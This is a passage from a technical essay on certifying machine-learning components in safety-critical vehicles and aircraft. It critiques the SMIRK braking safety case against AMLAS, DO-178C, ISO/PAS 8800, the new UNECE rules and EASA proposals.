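Each stage has a template argument that developers fill in with their own claims and evidence. The templates make omissions easier to spot, but developers still have to justify the numbers. For example, a camera that takes 30 images per second could report a non-existent stop sign every three or four seconds and still come close to meeting the 1% limit. That limit is acceptable only if later processing removes nearly all the false signs.

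Paterson and colleagues describe how to derive a per-frame requirement from a tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, but they do not work through the calculation. Pai derives such a requirement numerically for the No Entry sign. The conversion to mean average precision is also weak, because this score averages performance over many alarm thresholds, whereas a car uses one. A score of 0.90 therefore does not guarantee detection in 95% of frames. However, Paterson and colleagues ask developers to show that the threshold satisfies all three original requirements.

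The data requirements can also grow quickly. The example requires samples of every viable combination of six conditions, up to 1,728 combinations in all. When the data contained too little heavy rain, the remedy was to add synthetic images. The verification data should over-represent difficult cases, so developers would have to reweight the results by the operational profile before using them as a failure rate.

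Other teams have applied AMLAS to a system that recommends sepsis treatment and to one that raises wildfire alerts. Paterson and colleagues still regard three problems as open: how to define precise metrics for safety requirements, how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds, and how to check that the evidence remains valid in use.

### SMIRK, a complete case built on simulated data

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, and published the safety case, software and data. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and they warn against using it in a real vehicle.

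When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a YOLOv5 network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules checks that the detection is physically plausible. SMIRK brakes only if both checks pass.

The operational design domain is deliberately small. It consists of single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed. The car travels at up to 70 km/h. Even so, the safety case needed 34 items of documentation and evidence.

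The team identified two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the driver may still brake. If SMIRK brakes for no reason, the driver cannot prevent it, and a collision from behind could be fatal. The team adapted its numerical requirements mainly from earlier research. For instance, the 93% detection requirement comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and the team checked by experiment that it suited SMIRK. No calculation connects the requirements to a tolerable collision rate.

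The simulator generated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. The pedestrians were eight human figures, which moved at set speeds, angles and distances in front of a stationary car. Three of the figures appeared in the development data and two in the internal tests. The remaining three, a businesswoman, a child and a road worker, appeared only in the 208,884 verification images. Engineers who had not developed the network ran the verification.

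| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | Network with anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row understates performance because the team divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. Of the images with one, the network with the anomaly detector got 98.0% right.

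Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement, but this is true only because their results table uses a limit of 3% in the last row. The requirement is that 99% of sequences have no more than one miss, so the limit should be 1%. With that limit, neither version of SMIRK meets all four requirements, because the network alone has too many false detections and adding the anomaly detector causes too many sequences to have more than one miss.

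The anomaly detector caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them involved the road worker. Misses of the road worker rose from 54 to 2,600, or from 0.08% to 3.8% of the images that show him. This concentration is not visible in the overall miss rate of 3.2%. It matters because road workers spend more time on the road than most pedestrians, and because SMIRK continues to treat an object as an anomaly after rejecting it once. The team's log of erroneous behaviour covers children and partly visible pedestrians, but not the road worker.

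The number of images also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The verification images with pedestrians come from 1,848 scenarios, so each scenario contributed about 110 similar images. If a pedestrian's appearance determines whether the network works, the sample size is three, one for each pedestrian figure. Even if the three figures had been a random sample and had caused no problems, the failure-free rule would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 63% of possible figures cause problems.

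### Testing SMIRK as a whole system

The team also tested the complete braking system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes, then repeated them with small random changes. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes. Even if the 50 runs with pedestrians were independent encounters drawn at random, the result would show only that SMIRK fails to brake in at most 5.8% of encounters, with 95% confidence.

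The 25 scenarios in the published list cover only 21 of the 30 pairs formed by six appearances and five walking directions. Borg and colleagues report that the scenarios cover every pair of values of the test conditions, but 25 scenarios cannot cover all 30 of these pairs because each scenario covers only one.

The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 original scenarios. In one, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16.00 to 15.99 m/s before the collision. The test passed because it checked only whether SMIRK started to brake. Braking at 8 m/s² over the whole distance would have reduced the speed to about 3 m/s, so either the radar triggered late or the brakes took time to act. Testing the network alone could not have revealed this problem.

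Borg and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. The simulated world contained only what the team put there, so it included very few objects that the network could mistake for a pedestrian. All pedestrians had the same radar signature, and all shapes shared a simpler one, so more realistic signatures might have changed the results. The anomaly detector was unreliable at close range, and the team switched it off within 10 metres. They did not systematically analyse how the safety case would carry over to a real vehicle, but they expect the parts on data and deployment to change the most.

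The results therefore do not support an estimate of the failure rate on real roads. The safety case is most useful as a demonstration of the method. Its openness is also a strength, because outsiders can find errors such as the changed limit only if the requirements and results are public.

### Complete requirements and traceability

Under DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software that the FAA recognises, developers refine system requirements step by step until programmers can write code from them. They must then trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and trace the code back to requirements to find any that has none and may be an unintended function. Conventional requirements can also be wrong or incomplete, but reviewers can at least read them and argue about what is missing.

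SMIRK's top-level requirement, to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, is just as readable. The difficulty starts one level down, where eight simulated figures define "pedestrian". This illustrates the National Academies' point that the data serve as an incomplete specification.

The SMIRK team traced twelve requirements for the component to requirements for the data. For example, the requirement to recognise pedestrians of any size leads to data requirements for different distances and degrees of obstruction. A table of these links helps find gaps in a dataset. The team linked only two requirements to no data requirement. One of them is the limit on repeated misses in five images, which SMIRK with its anomaly detector does not meet as written.

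Requirements can be traced only as far as the data, because nobody can identify the weights that recognise children, or find an unintended function by looking for weights without a requirement. Testing can show that the network recognises the child in the dataset, but not which features it relies on to do so.

### Structural coverage

For the most critical airborne software, DO-178C's structural coverage requirements call for tests that execute every statement and branch and show that each condition in a decision can independently change the outcome. If a program brakes when an object is close and is a pedestrian, three tests are enough to cover that decision. Both conditions are true in one test, and a different condition is false in each of the other two. If some code remains untested, the tests or the requirements may be incomplete, or the code may be unnecessary.

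The code that runs a typical network contains few decisions of this kind. It mostly multiplies and adds numbers, so a single image can execute nearly every line. Developers can meet the conventional criterion easily but learn almost nothing from doing so about the behaviour stored in the weights.

SMIRK's safety case relies instead on covering a list of situations. Developers can check this list against the operational design domain but not against the network, which may distinguish between situations that the list treats as identical. For example, the team considered the road worker just another pedestrian, but the anomaly detector classified many images of him as anomalous.

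Conventional coverage has limits too. A program can pass every coverage test and still calculate the wrong braking distance if the requirement contains the same mistake. But conventional coverage uses the program itself to reveal gaps in the tests, and situation coverage has no equivalent way to find them.

### Random failures and systematic errors

Road vehicle safety standards distinguish between hardware and software in the same way as aviation standards. For functions at the highest integrity level, ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, recommends a target of less than 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures per hour. For software, it specifies methods for design, review and testing rather than a target error rate.

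Developers of learned components can object that assessors ask them for a number that developers of conventional software never had to provide. Passing the same 15,000 independent tests gives no stronger statistical evidence for a conventional program than for a network.

Developers of ordinary software supply other evidence in place of a measured failure rate. Reviewers can compare the code with its specification and can usually correct an error without changing unrelated functions. Much less of this evidence is available for a learned component, so the measured failure rate partly replaces what is missing. The rate is also easier to measure for a learned component, since detectors often fail once in tens or hundreds of images, whereas a mature control program may run for years without a failure.

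A measured rate cannot completely replace process rigour, so a reasonable safety case needs process evidence too. Conventional code still scales the image, runs the network and passes on its output, and mistakes in that code are ordinary software errors. Process evidence also includes independent verification, records of design decisions and control over data versions, all of which the SMIRK team could supply.

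The safety case must also show that the designers have planned for the component's errors, as the National Academies advise. SMIRK relies on the driver to handle them, which is plausible for a driver-assistance system but not for a driverless car.

### Independence of redundant channels

Engineers often use redundant hardware to meet strict limits on failure probability. They can multiply the failure probabilities of two units if they have excluded common causes of failure, such as a shared power supply. Two copies of the same software provide no protection against a software error, because both contain it. Developers can write different programs for the same task, but according to DO-178C, the protection this gives usually cannot be measured.

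Similarly, two networks with different architectures may have the same gaps if they were trained on the same data. In SMIRK, the pedestrian detector and the anomaly detector were trained on images of the same three figures in the same simulator. An assessor should therefore not treat their errors as independent merely because they are different types of network.

How the channels are combined also affects which hazard they protect against. Suppose three checks must agree before the car brakes, and each wrongly rejects 1% of pedestrians and wrongly accepts 1% of other objects. If the errors are independent, the car misses about 3% of pedestrians but brakes for only one in a million other objects. If the checks always make the same errors, the car misses only 1% of pedestrians but brakes for 1% of other objects, 10,000 times as many.

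Developers can run two networks on the same labelled images and count how often both fail. This is an advantage of learned components, because joint failures are much harder to count in programs that almost never fail. However, the count is reliable only for common failures under the conditions covered by the data, so it cannot justify multiplying very small failure probabilities.

### Qualification of tools and data generators

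Aviation developers must qualify a software tool if it replaces a required activity and nobody checks its output. Qualification is stricter for a tool that could introduce an error into the product, such as a code generator, than for one that could only fail to detect an error, such as a test checker.

A data generator can introduce faults into a network through errors in the training images, and hide those faults through errors in the test images. SMIRK's simulator produced the training images, the test images and the correct labels, and also ran the tests of the whole system, so a single mistake in it could have both effects.

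Borg and colleagues treated the simulator's labels as accurate by definition, though they inspected a sample by hand. They show one image in which the labelled box is probably too large because of a single stray pixel below the pedestrian's arm. The network drew a smaller box, which the test counted as a false detection.

Conventional qualification can check the labels from a renderer that derives them from geometry, because such a renderer has a specification. Testers can place an object at a known position and check that the software calculates the right bounding box. Developers still need separate evidence about the gap between simulation and reality, and that evidence applies only to the component and conditions they have compared.

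Generative models are harder to qualify. No specification defines the correct image for "a rainy street at night", and a new version of the model may produce different images from the same prompt. As with any other tool, developers can avoid qualifying the model if they check all of its output, but checking every image loses much of the saving in labour.

Training software is easier to handle because, if an error in it produces a bad network, tests of the finished network can reveal the problem. Paterson and colleagues apply this principle to a network trained with one software library and run in the car with a lighter one. The lighter version stores the weights less precisely, so they repeat the verification on the final hardware.

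### Re-verification after a change

When programmers change conventional software, they use the links between requirements, code and tests to work out what the change could affect, then repeat the relevant tests. This analysis can miss side effects, but correcting the windscreen-wiper program does not normally require retesting the brakes.

Retraining a network leaves no such unaffected part, so the developers have to repeat the whole verification. For the network alone, this often takes little time. SMIRK's median processing time was 22 milliseconds per image, so one computer could process all 208,884 verification images in about 77 minutes. Testing the whole vehicle on a track or road would take much longer.

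Finding fresh verification data can be harder. If developers retrain SMIRK because it performs badly on the road worker, they need new images, preferably of different road workers, for the next independent test.

Repeated attempts also increase the chance of accepting a bad version. Suppose 20 retrained versions each have a failure probability exactly at the permitted limit, and each undergoes a fresh test at the 95% confidence level. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The safety case should therefore record the versions that failed as well as the one that passed.

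Changes outside the component can also invalidate the evidence. Paterson and colleagues describe a prostate cancer diagnosis system whose deployment revealed new hazards. In one, the system classified a sample correctly but marked too little of the diseased tissue. The developers had to reconsider the original hazard analysis because it had missed a requirement, which further testing against the old requirements would not have fixed.

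### Rules for road vehicles

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, but as a publicly available specification (PAS) it has a lower status than a full international standard. It covers safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, architectural protection, tools, verification and the evidence for an assurance argument. Developers who use generated data therefore have to justify both the data and the tools that produced them.

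On 24 June 2026, the vehicle regulations forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) voted to add the same rules for fully autonomous driving systems to two international agreements. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for such systems. Countries that apply the 1958 agreement will accept each other's approvals, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual acceptance.

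The AFP report quotes an official who expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), which reproduces the UN's account, puts this about one month after adoption. The January date is more plausible for the 1958 agreement, under which new regulations normally take effect about six months after countries are notified.

The main demands are:

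- **Safety management.** Manufacturers must run an audited system that covers the vehicle's whole life.
- **Safety case.** They must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human.
- **Testing.** They must combine simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal, explains.
- **Generated tests.** Their test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria.
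- **Monitoring.** They must record safety data and report on performance after the vehicles enter service.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the draft relies on a safety case rather than a single performance threshold. The forum's session report, which GlobalAutoRegs reproduces, also describes less reliance on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria. This approach lets manufacturers use new methods, but assessors must decide whether a given comparison between simulation and reality is good enough.

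The rules exclude driver-assistance systems such as SMIRK. A fully automated system with a safety case like SMIRK's would not meet them, because SMIRK was tested only in simulation. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation (FIA), also urges caution, describing the regulations as the start of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

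### Proposals for aviation

Aviation is at an earlier stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates the proposal to 10 November 2025. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reported that the consultation would last three months and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

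The proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. It builds on EASA's earlier guidance, which introduced "learning assurance" as a counterpart to the assurance process for conventional software. The AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. EASA slides relate the agency's earlier objectives to the Act's data requirements, including the duty to examine data for biases that could affect health and safety.

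These requirements also apply to generated data. A developer using the runway images without fog, for example, would have to restrict the claim to clear weather or add suitable data. The requirement to be "sufficiently representative" does not specify how many foggy approaches are enough for a given failure budget, so the safety case still needs a calculation and an operational profile.

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are preparing more specific guidance, which they call ARP6983 and ED-324 respectively. They formed their joint committee in 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out what a standard for machine learning in safety-critical aircraft and ground systems would require. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In June 2026, however, EUROCAE's annual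 report (2026) still listed ED-324 among the standards under development. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives target dates in June 2027 for supporting information and a separate analysis of reinforcement learning.

Until the guidance is final, aircraft developers have no settled industry standard for using a learned component's test results as certification evidence. They can agree on a method with the regulator for one project, but cannot assume another regulator will accept it.

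### Confidence in the argument

As regulators rely more on safety cases, how assessors decide whether to believe them matters more. Conventional practice depends mainly on independent review and expert judgement. AMLAS also lets developers add an argument about why a piece of evidence deserves confidence, but it does not require a probability.

The SMIRK team used formal inspections, in which reviewers study a document separately and then compare their findings. To estimate how many problems the reviewers had missed, the team used a method that biologists use to count animals. If two reviewers find 20 and 15 problems, and 10 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15/10, or 30. They have found 25 between them, so about five remain. The estimate is too low if some problems are easy for everyone to find and others are hard. The inspections covered the requirements and data documents, not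 the test results, and the change from 1% to 3% remained in the published case.

Some researchers want to calculate the probability that a safety case's main claim is true. Critics object that the answer can depend more on the method than on the evidence, which is one source of the implausible results that *Safe AI* warns of. Suppose each of the 34 items in an AMLAS case has a 99% chance of being adequate. If their defects are independent, the chance that all 34 are adequate is 71%. Otherwise, it can range from 66% to 99%, depending on how the defects overlap. Developers could also raise the result by merging items, without changing the evidence.

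Another objection is that a precise number can distract assessors from hazards that nobody has considered. An assessor who assigned 99% to each item of the SMIRK case could still overlook the road worker. Borg and colleagues cite researchers on learned perception who argue that accuracy metrics alone are not enough to judge safety, and that how to tell when a safety case has covered a concern well enough is still an open question.

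Defenders of numerical confidence can reply that expert judgement has the same weaknesses, but they are harder to see. Assessors who accept a safety case for a component with a strict limit on failures are implicitly claiming that their doubts about the case are small enough for that limit.

A simple calculation shows how small the doubts have to be. Let *p* be the failure probability if the argument is sound, *d* the probability that it is unsound, and *q* the failure probability in that case. The overall failure probability is

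$$(1-d)\,p + d\,q$$

Suppose the argument supports a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, the assessor is 90% confident in it, and the component would fail on 1% of encounters if the argument were wrong. The overall probability is then about 0.0011, more than five times the No Entry sign component's budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴. To meet that budget, the assessor would need to be about 99% confident. More tests on the same simulator would reduce the sampling error but not the doubt about the simulator. Kläs and colleagues deal with some doubts of this kind by including the chance of wrong labels and out-of-scope use in the failure probability.

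The formula is useful for finding out which of the two estimates, *d* or *q*, matters to the decision. If the decision changes when confidence in the simulator falls from 99% to 95%, the developers should put their remaining effort into comparisons with real data, or limit the damage the component can do when it fails. Critics can still object that both estimates are guesses, and they are right that the result alone should not decide whether a system is safe.
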